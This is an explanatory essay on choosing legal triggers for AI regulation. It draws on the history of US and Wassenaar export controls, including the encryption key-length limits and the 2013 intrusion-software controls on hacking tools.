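# Regulating AI by artifact, by capability or by output

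## What does a regulatory trigger attach to, and how do export lists classify things?

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what a rule should cover. It can apply to the chips and files developers use to build a system, to what the system can do, or to the text, code and images it produces. Officials who write export controls have faced the same choice since the Second World War, because they have to specify which machine tools, computers and programs companies need permission to sell abroad. Their lists reflect decades of practice in describing technology for legal purposes. In January 2025, US officials extended one of those lists to AI models by adding an entry for the learned numbers, called weights, of the most advanced ones.

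### Triggers and duties

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings an item, a company or an act under a rule. The duty is what the rule then requires, such as keeping records or obtaining a licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping. Congress could change the revenue threshold or the record-keeping requirements without changing the other. This matters for AI law because a lighter duty does not correct a trigger that covers the wrong models.

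An artifact trigger attaches to a thing and its measurable properties. For example, US law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children of 12 and under, and a laboratory can check compliance by testing a sample. A capability trigger attaches to what something can do, and an output trigger to what it produces. The Clean Air Act combines both in one of its permit programmes, which covers plants that emit "or have the potential to emit" 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in certain industries, and 250 tons in all others. Actual emissions are an output, while the amount a plant could emit at full capacity is a capability. If that amount reaches the threshold, the owner needs a permit even if the plant is half idle.

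In AI, artifact triggers include a chip's speed, a model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP) and a model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware can run). A test result showing that a model can find software flaws would be a capability trigger, and a faked video or working malware would be an output trigger.

How well each of these triggers holds up depends on whether it resists evasion and reclassification. A trigger resists evasion if a company cannot easily change its product or transaction to fall outside the rule while the danger remains. The lead limit is weak here in one respect, because a toymaker could satisfy it by switching to another toxic metal, which would leave the child no safer. A trigger resists reclassification if nobody can easily move an item into another legal category without changing what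 the item can do.

Companies have an obvious motive to reclassify, but governments do it too, as they did with the short-lived export-list entry for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on items with both civilian and military uses, created the entry in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The entry covered the weights of any closed-weight model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, trained on more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed that announcement in *U.S. Department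 of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Its lawyers concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, even though Commerce was acting as if it were gone. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Over 22 months, the weights of a large closed model could go from unlisted to listed, then to listed but not enforced, then back to unlisted, without any change to the weights themselves.

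Such moves can be reasonable, because technology ages and an unrevised list would soon restrict ordinary consumer goods. But anyone relying on a rule for protection needs to know how easily officials can lift it, as well as how easily companies can get around it.

### Why rules use proxies

Few triggers are defined by the thing lawmakers worry about. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at the request of California's governor, define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They see two built-in faults. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold takes effect at a single point. A threshold also has to use something measurable "even where the underlying risk cannot be fully measured". A legislature may worry that a model will help someone attack a power grid, but it cannot measure that risk directly,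 so it uses a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of training operations, which the European Union used in its AI Act.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule and choosing the measure closest to it, but practical concerns can count against that measure. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. This timing limits the duties a trigger can support. A rule about handling training data, for example, comes too late if the company learns only after deployment that the rule applies to it. People also have to agree on how to measure, and outsiders have to be able to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, an approach the researchers say can lead to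 "widespread null compliance".

They sort thresholds by properties of the developer (such as headcount), the cost of development (such as compute), the finished model, and its impact (such as number of users), rather than by artifact, capability and output. Under their scheme, a toy's lead content and a model's score on a hacking benchmark are both properties of the finished product, but they differ in how open they are to evasion. Careless testing doesn't change how much lead is in the toy, whereas a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do.

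### Two lists and a numbering system

Export controls are the oldest large-scale use of such proxies for technology. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains how two US departments share the work. The State Department controls weapons under the Arms Export Control Act, using the US Munitions List. Commerce, through BIS, controls dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using the Commerce Control List. An exporter first has to work out which department has authority.

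Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of its export regulations, Commerce has jurisdiction over nearly everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere, apart from items that another department controls and some categories of public information. An item can fall within the regulations without needing a licence. Goods that are covered but not on the list go into a residual class called EAR99, and most restrictions on them depend on the buyer, the destination and the intended use.

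Listed goods have an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read one. In 2A226, an entry for valves, the 2 stands for materials processing, one of ten broad categories, and the A for equipment, one of five groups in every category. The remaining digits indicate the reason for control, which for numbers from 200 to 299 is the spread of nuclear weapons. BIS's *Part 772*, the chapter of definitions, reproduces the entry's technical parameters. The entry covers valves that have a nominal size of 5 mm or more and a bellows seal, and are made entirely of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. An otherwise identical 4.9 mm valve is not covered. This is a pure artifact trigger. It is easy to check with a gauge and a materials test, and a manufacturer can tell exactly which valves it covers.

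Whether an item needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its classification. A chart lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and a cross in a cell means that the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. In a BIS example with a made-up entry, an exporter wants to send an item worth $10,000 to Chad. The chart shows a cross for national security, and one exception only covers items worth up to $5,000, so the exporter checks another. The same item might not need a licence for a different country.

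### Software, knowledge and the question of purpose

The list can describe a valve by its diameter, but software and know-how are harder to measure, so it mostly defines them by their connection to something else. Group D covers software and group E covers technology, which here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether in a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. A D or E entry commonly refers to a piece of equipment in group A and covers the related software or information. Two tests determine how close the connection has to be.

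"Required" is the stricter term because it covers only the portion of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that becomes subject to control at 400 MHz. If techniques A, B and C let a manufacturer reach at most 399 MHz, none of them is "required". If adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz, D and E are "required" and A, B and C remain uncontrolled, even though the manufacturer needs all five.

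Practitioners call the test for "specially designed" catch and release. The catch is broad, covering any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part or software for use in or with a listed item. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded radio signal that could, in principle, set off an explosive charge. The entry for detonating equipment does not cover the opener because its range and coding fall far short of what such equipment needs. It would cover a device with longer range and signals specific to blasting caps.

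The release then excludes many parts and programs, including anything its maker developed as a general-purpose product, with no particular commodity or type of commodity in mind. Another release covers products developed for use with both listed and ordinary commercial goods. To claim either, a company needs documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans or contracts. Two programs with identical functions can therefore be classified differently if only one team kept its early marketing plan. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has a parallel definition for munitions in *§ 120.41 Specially designed*.

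Some entries apply regardless of what an item was designed for. In the controls on missile technology, "usable in" and "capable of" mean that an item is suitable for a purpose, whether or not anyone designed or adapted it for that purpose. For example, BIS says that any memory circuit built to military specification would count as "capable of" operating in a guidance system. So export law already contains a capability trigger that covers much more than its purpose tests do.

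### Ways out, and ways back in

Most published information and software falls outside the regulations. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, material counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance through a library or an open subscription. Results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are also outside. Officials still control some published encryption software, and files that are ready to load into a machine that makes a gun, because they regard publication itself as the danger. On an ordinary reading, the exclusion covers an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. This creates an odd incentive, since a company could take its model out of the regulations by releasing the weights to the public.

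Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. It is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS does not apply this rule to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Whether model weights count as software or as technology can therefore matter a good deal to a laboratory with international staff.

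Catch-all controls can cover items that the list leaves out. They attach to the end use or the end user, regardless of the item's technical description. Cremean notes that US-origin items remain subject to them even without an ECCN. The government can also impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. Catch-all controls place little burden on ordinary trade, but they depend on somebody knowing, or having reason to suspect, what the buyer intends.

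In most cases, the exporter applies all these tests. BIS writes its sample analysis in the first person, as an exporter reasoning to a conclusion. A company in doubt can ask BIS for an official classification, or seek a commodity jurisdiction determination on which department's list applies. Self-classification allows the system to handle the volume of modern trade, but it also means that every ambiguous term is first interpreted by the party with the most to gain from a lenient reading.

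Officials can also move whole classes of goods between lists. In 2013 BIS created a series of entries on its own list for munitions that the President had decided no longer belonged on the State Department's list. These items have a 6 after the group letter and are called the "600 series". A military aircraft part that moved was the same part with the same function, but its exporter now dealt with a different department under different rules. BIS also uses temporary numbers for goods that it thinks deserve control but has not yet permanently classified, so an unlisted item can become a listed one before anyone has settled on a technical description of it.

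### A targeting model and a chatbot

In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how such tests apply to AI algorithms, training data and models. He starts with the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common control lists and then put them into national law. The Arrangement's wording is close to the American wording, though its test for software is "specially designed or modified", and Brockmann stresses that states differ in how strictly they interpret it.

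Suppose an arms manufacturer trains a small vision model on thermal images of armoured vehicles, each labelled with the point a munition should hit, and builds the model into a fire-control system that is on the munitions list. Suppose also that a software company trains a general chatbot on a large share of the public internet and sells access to offices and schools. The chatbot can interpret images too, and can help an engineer write targeting code.

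The underlying learning algorithms are little help in classifying the export in either case. Brockmann thinks basic algorithms have so many applications that they would mostly fail the "required" test, even where the finished model is controlled. The training data is more useful for classification. Raw images have no particular purpose, but selecting, structuring and labelling them gives them one, and a set of tank images labelled with aim points has very few innocent uses. The model trained on them has the same purpose. It gives a controlled weapon system a specific function, so it is software specially designed for that system, which the Wassenaar munitions list covers under entry ML21. If the manufacturer ships the data or the weights as technical information, the matching entry is ML22. None of this material is public, and the contract with the defence ministry would defeat any claim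 to a general-purpose release, so the manufacturer needs a licence.

The chatbot's exporter would first look for an entry that describes it, but the one US entry written for large models by training compute no longer exists. The exporter would then check for a link to a controlled item. The company did not develop the chatbot for a weapon, and no part of it is peculiarly responsible for a weapon's range or accuracy in the way that techniques D and E are responsible for the step past 400 MHz. The American definition might arguably cover the chatbot as software used "in or with" listed equipment, but the release for general-purpose items would then exclude it, with the company's marketing plans as proof. If the company published the weights, or sold the program at retail without restrictions, the exemption for public material would probably apply as well. The remaining controls are the catch-alls,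 which in the multilateral version that SIPRI describes cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. A sale to a trading company with a plausible website would not trigger any of them.

The chatbot escapes control because these tests require a special relationship between an item and a controlled use, and a general model has none. It may help with targeting, possibly more than the small model does, but the same weights also draft letters and correct homework. A buyer could then train the chatbot further on the labelled tank images. The result might well count as software "modified" for a weapon, but the modification may have taken place in another country, on the buyer's own machines. Brockmann notes that transfers of models are almost always intangible and that authorities often need digital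 forensics to detect a violation.

He notes in the system's favour that many arms producers prefer to collect and label their own data, or to commission a proprietary set, which leaves the kind of evidence a purpose test needs. That was a fair description of narrow military models, but it becomes less reassuring as general models get good enough to replace bespoke ones. Some of his proposals, such as new list entries for specific technologies like facial recognition and clearer official guidance on "required", would mainly make the rules more precise for narrow systems. Wider military end-use controls would also cover general models, as long as the exporter knows who the customer is.

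A rule that borrowed the "capable of" wording from the missile controls would cover the chatbot, along with every rival product of similar ability, including the copy a school uses to mark essays. Brockmann rules out such broad coverage because controlling all transfers of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary commerce.

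## What happened when encryption was controlled by its strength?

US export officials faced an early version of the chatbot problem with encryption, a general product that had a large civilian market but could also be used by foreign armies and intelligence services. Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone who has the key can read it. From 1992 to 2000, the US government tried to separate civilian products from military ones by key length, measured in bits. In theory, key length was an excellent artifact trigger, because it is a whole number that an engineer can check and a longer key generally makes a stronger cipher. Officials raised the limit twice and then largely gave it up.

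### Ciphers as munitions

For most of the Cold War, officials did not need to measure the strength of encryption. Until 1983, every export of cryptography required an individual licence from the State Department, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study for Congress. The munitions rules covered any system or software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", a very broad capability trigger. This breadth caused little trouble while almost all buyers were armies and foreign ministries.

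Banks and computer companies changed the market for encryption. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data. By 1986 the National Security Agency (NSA) had certified more than 400 products that used DES, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and advises on export licences.

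Munitions licences suited sellers of encryption products badly. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that approval took weeks or months, and that the exporter had to name the final customer, whom a company selling through resellers often did not know. Their account is expert but not neutral, since Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography and both researchers worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems.

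Officials wanted a way to release civilian ciphers while still controlling military ones. Diffie and Landau compare the method officials chose, sorting ciphers by strength, to sorting guns by calibre. Small arms have civilian uses such as hunting, artillery has none, and calibre distinguishes the two.

The comparison with weapons fails because hunters have no use for a howitzer, whereas banks want ciphers as strong as any army's. Diffie and Landau write that a system fit to protect a billion-dollar funds transfer "is indistinguishable from one adequate to protect a top-secret message". Any threshold would therefore either deny banks the ciphers they want or release ciphers strong enough for an army. Some products are recognisably military, such as the sets that identify aircraft to military radar or equipment hardened for use in the field, but those features belong to the equipment around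 the cipher. The products that were hard to classify ran on ordinary office computers, which work the same way for military and civilian users.

The government's exemptions support this argument. The State Department released encryption products of any strength from the munitions list if their makers intended them only for banking or money transactions. It had to base this exemption on purpose because a limit on strength would have kept the banks' products on the list.

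### What one bit does

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. Each added bit doubles the work, so going from 40 bits to 56 makes the search 2^16, or 65,536, times longer. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month by the crudest techniques. The other key lengths in the dispute would have taken far longer at that speed.

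| Key length | Possible keys | Search time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | about 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 2.6 × 10^25 years |

An attacker can split the search among many machines, so 65,536 such computers could break a 56-bit message in a month. Every time computers double in speed, a cipher effectively loses one bit of strength, so a fixed limit permits less protection each year.

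Diffie and Landau observe that very strong encryption systems seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak ones. A programmer could move a product between the civilian and military categories, in either direction, by changing one number.

Key length is also an incomplete measure of strength, because a badly designed cipher can be weak even with a long key. The 1992 rules therefore named two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4, both trade secrets of RSA Data Security. Public-key ciphers, which programs typically use to agree on a key, need much longer keys for the same strength, so the rules set a separate limit of 512 bits for them.

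To check compliance, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product, and a correct result qualified the product automatically. This showed that the product contained the approved cipher, but not that the cipher would stay there, so the rules also required that neither the user nor another program could alter the encryption or its key size.

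Even if encryption strength could have been measured perfectly, the limit would have matched the government's worry poorly. Interception equipment has to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but once many do, the interceptor's disks fill with material that still has to be decrypted, even if each message is weakly protected. Widespread 40-bit encryption would therefore have hurt the NSA, while leaving a company's product plans readable within a month. Diffie and Landau doubt that the 40-bit limit pleased either side.

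### From 40 bits to any length

The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the government and the software industry. Mass-market programs that met certain technical conditions moved from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. Officials published the conditions in a State Department newsletter rather than the Federal Register, the official journal for US regulations, which let them change the conditions without asking for public comment.

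The government also looked for a way to permit stronger ciphers without losing access to messages. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher and left copies of the keys with federal agencies. Almost every written comment opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994. Few chose to use it. In 1995 officials offered to ease export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held copies of the keys.

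In 1996 the National Research Council published the full study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would on balance do more good than harm, and that products using 56-bit DES should be easy to export. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and many critics of the controls had expected them to back the administration. The panel also wanted the government to raise the threshold periodically as technology advanced, Tech Monitor reported. Regular revision would have kept the limit from becoming outdated as quickly, but it would not have helped distinguish civilian users, such as banks, from military ones.

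The Clinton administration first changed which list encryption was on, rather than the strength limit. An executive order of 15 November 1996 moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) carried this out in December with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The Commerce list had advantages for other goods, because officials had to decide within 120 days, courts could review their decisions, and officials had to consider whether foreign companies sold equivalent products.

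Encryption was reclassified without some of these advantages, and much of its old treatment remained. The executive order suspended the duty to consider foreign supply, on the grounds that US exports could still do harm even if comparable products were available abroad, and that arguing the matter in court could reveal secrets. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) reproduces the order's wording. Commerce also gave encryption its own reason for control and denied encryption software the exclusion for published material. According to Diffie and Landau, even the staff moved from the State Department.

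That autumn the administration also offered to let companies export DES products fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for building in access for the authorities. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government relaxed the rules for keys of up to 56 bits without requiring key recovery. A licence exception for key-recovery products remained until BIS removed it as obsolete in *Encryption Simplification* (2008).

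In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling products with keys of 56 bits or less, and mass-market products with keys of 64 bits or less. This tightened the rules for mass-market software, which an older general note had let countries export with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration called that note a loophole. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration, though each member state could still decide how to apply it. By then, users around the world expected 128-bit keys.

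In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could now export encryption products of any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review.

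A few numerical thresholds remained. Mass-market products above 64 bits did not move to a lighter category, which needed no licence for most destinations, until June 2002 (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2002). BIS's current guidance, *Decontrol*, still uses 56 bits as a floor, and its main licence exception, *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, uses 80 bits for certain large network equipment. These thresholds now identify products too weak to need examination or help define a narrow class of equipment, and no longer have to separate civilian users from military ones.

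### Printed code, shared code and foreign code

While the limits were in force, people found several ways around them. The best known was to print a program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, and the investigation ended without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the two are connected, which is plausible but unproven.

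*Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide for open-source developers (Hecker, 2000), explains that a printed book of encryption code fell outside the regulations, while the same code on a disk needed a licence. The government said it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for its value as information. That distinction made some sense when typing in a long program by hand was a serious obstacle, but anyone abroad with a scanner could turn the printed code into controlled software.

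Source code on a disk posed a different problem, because anyone who has it can edit it. If a company exported a 40-bit program as source code, the buyer could lengthen the key. The State Department had recognised this early. When it moved a product to Commerce's jurisdiction, it usually moved only the compiled object code, which is hard to modify, and kept the source code on the munitions list. Hecker found the same logic in the 1999 rules, whose exceptions for encryption software required companies to distribute it in compiled form. Since officials almost never granted licences for software outside those exceptions, he concluded that there was essentially no legal way to export encryption source code electronically, except to Canada.

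Open-source development made such a ban hard to sustain. Diffie and Landau argue that the policy assumed a finished, packaged product from an identifiable manufacturer who could be held responsible for it, but open-source software came from loose groups of programmers in many countries. Developers could export an open-source operating system from the United States without encryption, and programmers abroad could then add it far more easily than they could to a proprietary system.

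Buyers had a simpler alternative in foreign companies. American computer companies typically made more than half of their sales abroad, where competitors from Europe and Asia were glad to supply the security that US law restricted. Under the munitions rules, officials blocked sales they judged unwise, even when the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Foreign competition soon put pressure on the 2000 reform too. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption controls among its members and close trading partners, and on 17 July the US government announced similar changes.

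Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, took the dispute over source code to court. He wanted to publish the code of a new cryptographic algorithm electronically, and argued that the licensing rules violated his right to free speech. A federal district court sided with him in 1996, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, but the rehearing never took place. After the new regulations appeared, the government asked the court to declare the case moot, and the court agreed. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although it is famous as a victory for the view that code is speech.

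### Encryption that a buyer could add or unlock

A limit on key length applies only to encryption that a product contains. Companies could leave the encryption out and let customers add it, or include it but switch it off. Regulators had to decide whether to classify such a product by what it did when it was exported or by what it could do later.

Hecker's example of what developers called "crypto with a hole" is a program that does no encryption of its own but can call a separate encryption library through PKCS#11, a standard interface made for that purpose. The Commerce Department's list covered software "specially designed or modified" for the use of controlled encryption software. Hecker reasoned that the program counted as encryption software because it had code written to call such a library. A program with a general-purpose interface presumably did not, even if some of the libraries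 it could load did encryption. Two programs could thus give a customer the same cipher, but only the one with the specialised interface needed a licence.

In January 2000 officials added a formal definition of an "open cryptographic interface". *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), the Commerce Department's guide to the new rules, describes it as one that lets customers or other parties insert their own cryptography without the manufacturer's help. To count as closed, a product needs a mechanism that restricts access to its cryptography, such as accepting only modules with a valid digital signature. Others can still extend the product, but the manufacturer has to be involved, which gives the government a company to hold responsible.

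The reformed rules no longer tried to limit key length, but they were stricter about open interfaces, which let others replace the cipher. A company whose product had passed review could go from 56-bit DES to 168-bit triple DES by sending the government a letter, as long as nothing else about the encryption changed. A product with an open interface still needed a licence for most of the world, though from October 2000 a licence exception covered the European Union and eight other countries. BIS keeps a version of this arrangement today, with a formal classification request and a list of eligible countries.

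The rules changed more often for products with their encryption switched off. The 2000 guide calls this "dormant cryptography", meaning components that the maker has deliberately disabled and that the customer needs something else, usually a separate purchase, to enable. At that point Commerce controlled both the dormant product and whatever enabled it. This rule was hard to evade, but a company could need permission to ship a machine that could not yet encrypt anything.

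In 2010 the rules introduced the term "cryptographic activation". The encryption control no longer covered equipment if nobody could enable its cryptography without an additional mechanism, such as a licence key that the maker kept secure and tied to that equipment. The control covered the means of activation instead. A company could ship one model of router everywhere and seek permission only when it turned on the encryption for a particular customer.

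In May 2015 BIS revised the new definition. Its Federal Register notice, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), explains that the original wording did not explicitly exclude certain circumstances in which a manufacturer could circumvent the controls. The explanation does not describe those circumstances, but the definition in BIS's current guidance, *Cryptographic Activation*, suggests what they were. It requires the manufacturer's mechanism for activating encryption to be unique to a single unit, or to one customer who has several. Without that condition, a company could ship routers with their encryption off and then give out one code that unlocked them all.

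Today a product with securely locked encryption stays outside the main entry until someone activates the encryption. If the lock is not secure, the control applies from the start. BIS also prevents exporters from treating the key as an ordinary string of characters. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, a newer provision gives a software key the same classification as the product it unlocks.

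This approach works when one company controls the only practical way to unlock a capability. It would not stop a buyer who can add the missing capability on their own, as the chatbot's buyer does by training it on tank images.

### Retail goods, government customers and public code

The 2000 rules controlled encryption by how a company sold its product and to whom, instead of by key length. Once officials had reviewed a "retail" encryption product, its maker could export it to almost any customer, including foreign governments. A product usually qualified as retail if it was sold in shops, designed for individual consumers, or sold in large volume by post, telephone or internet. It did not qualify if it was customised for a buyer, needed substantial support, served as network infrastructure, or had cryptography that users could easily change.

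Commerce gave no exact figure for "large volume", but said that most qualifying products sold thousands of units a month. A new company could submit sales forecasts. Officials admitted that for some products it was practically impossible to control who the end user would be, so they stopped trying to control those products and concentrated on equipment sold under contract to known customers.

For products outside the retail category, the rules came to depend on who was buying. Companies could sell to private buyers 30 days after asking for a classification, unless the government objected, but sales to foreign governments needed a licence. These rules closely matched the NSA's concerns. Diffie and Landau note that the agency's main targets were national communication systems, and the retail category excluded the high-capacity equipment that runs them.

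The rules were lightest for publicly available source code. A developer who charged no fee or royalty on commercial products built with the code only had to send the government a copy or a web address by the time of publication. The code needed no review, and the developer did not have to check who downloaded it.

The new triggers also had unclear boundaries. The same cipher could count as retail in a home router but be restricted in a telephone company's switch. The rules also gave retail status to products that worked like existing retail products, which left less room for repackaging. The definition of a government customer excluded schools, hospitals and telephone companies, among others, but Diffie and Landau report continuing friction over partly state-owned bodies.

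Checks on internet sales were especially weak. For restricted products, a website had to confirm that the visitor's address did not belong to a foreign government, and the visitor had to state that the software was not for government use. One company, BMC Engineering, told Commerce that the control was unenforceable online because nobody could verify the information.

Still, the reform moved much of the trade out of licensing. In the 2000 fiscal year, officials processed 1,094 encryption licence applications, 37 percent fewer than the year before, and denied 9. From mid-January to the end of that fiscal year, they reviewed 1,077 products with keys longer than 64 bits and gave 65 percent of them retail status.

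### Did the controls buy time?

Defenders of the controls can reply that nobody expected them to last for ever, and a rule meant to cause delay can succeed even if everyone eventually gets round it. Senior intelligence officials who spoke to the National Research Council's panel accepted that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run. The panel concluded that the controls had two main purposes, to delay the spread of strong cryptography and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products.

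Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, nonetheless write that the policy lasted fifty years and "succeeded for forty". It even worked inside the United States, where no law restricted the use of encryption. Two versions of a program were expensive to make and awkward to connect, so companies often sold the weaker export version at home. Assessing its own controls in 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration argued that they could still be very effective, because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and commercial sales could be traced. It admitted in the same report that open-source encryption was harder to police.

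The forty good years are weak evidence for regulating by key length, however. For nearly all of that time, the government controlled every cipher as a munition, and most of the customers were governments. The key-length limits came only in the final decade, when the policy was failing. They probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for a few years, since the browsers that anyone abroad could freely download had 40-bit and later 56-bit encryption. But Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulty and weak demand for how little of the world's communication was encrypted by 2000, and these causes are hard to separate. The limits also left ordinary users with weaker protection.

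The controls remained more effective for monitoring. After the 2000 reform, companies still had to submit most strong commercial products for review, and many had to report their sales. They sent one copy of each classification request to the Commerce Department and another to Fort Meade, Maryland, the NSA's headquarters.

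## What happened when hacking tools were controlled by their function?

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, then 41 states, added hacking tools to their shared list of dual-use goods. France and Britain had proposed the controls out of concern for human rights, since governments could buy commercial spyware and use it against their own citizens (EFF et al., 2015). Hacking tools have no measurable property comparable to the length of an encryption key, so the members defined them by what they do. That makes this control the closest precedent for regulating an AI model by its abilities.

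### The 2013 definition

The central term is "intrusion software". *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the BIS proposal for bringing the controls into US law, gives the agreed definition, which has two conditions. First, the program's maker must have "specially designed" or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. Second, the program must either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course so that the machine carries out instructions from outside.

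The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking a company's equipment. Without the last exclusion, software that helps a firm recover a stolen laptop might have met the definition, because it may hide from the thief and send back data.

The members defined intrusion software but did not control it. Wassenaar Arrangement (2016) slides give two reasons. Every instance of the software is different, and any infected device could become an export violation, so a traveller whose laptop had picked up a virus might have needed a licence to take it abroad. The members controlled related items instead. The entry that became 4A005 on the US list covers systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Entry 4D004 covers software for the same tasks, and 4E001.c covers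 the technology (know-how) for developing intrusion software.

This two-step structure confused people. The digital-rights group Access Now called the controls "controversial and poorly understood", partly because the definition was separate from the entries that used it.

### Why defenders objected

In May 2015 BIS proposed a strict version for the United States. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost no licence exceptions would have applied. BIS stated that the entries covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's network with permission. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS also planned to refuse licences by default for tools with rootkits, which conceal an intruder's presence, or with zero-day exploits, which attack flaws still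 unknown to the software's maker. It could have demanded parts of an applicant's source code. BIS acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research.

BIS received almost 300 comments. It later wrote in *Information Security Controls* (2021) that many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, licensing would burden legitimate business, and the control on know-how could cripple security research.

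The last complaint exposed the main weakness of defining a tool by its function. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it, to prove to the manufacturer that the danger is real. On a modern computer, the exploit usually has to defeat a protective countermeasure and make a program run instructions supplied from outside, so it meets both parts of the definition. The researcher could have exported the exploit itself without a licence, but might have needed one to explain how it worked to a manufacturer in Germany or, because of the deemed export rule, to a foreign colleague at the next desk. A spyware company writes much the same code but differs from the researcher in whom it tells and why.

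Katie Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 language accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, "threatening catastrophic delays for defenders". She runs a security company and served on the US expert group that later renegotiated the text.

### How negotiators repaired the control

BIS dropped its proposal, and US negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. The members published three main changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording about intrusion software from "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". They excluded programs limited to updating software with the owner's permission. Most importantly for researchers, they exempted know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which means sharing information with whoever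 is responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack.

In making these changes, the negotiators kept the definition of intrusion software, which describes its function, and added conditions about the people involved.

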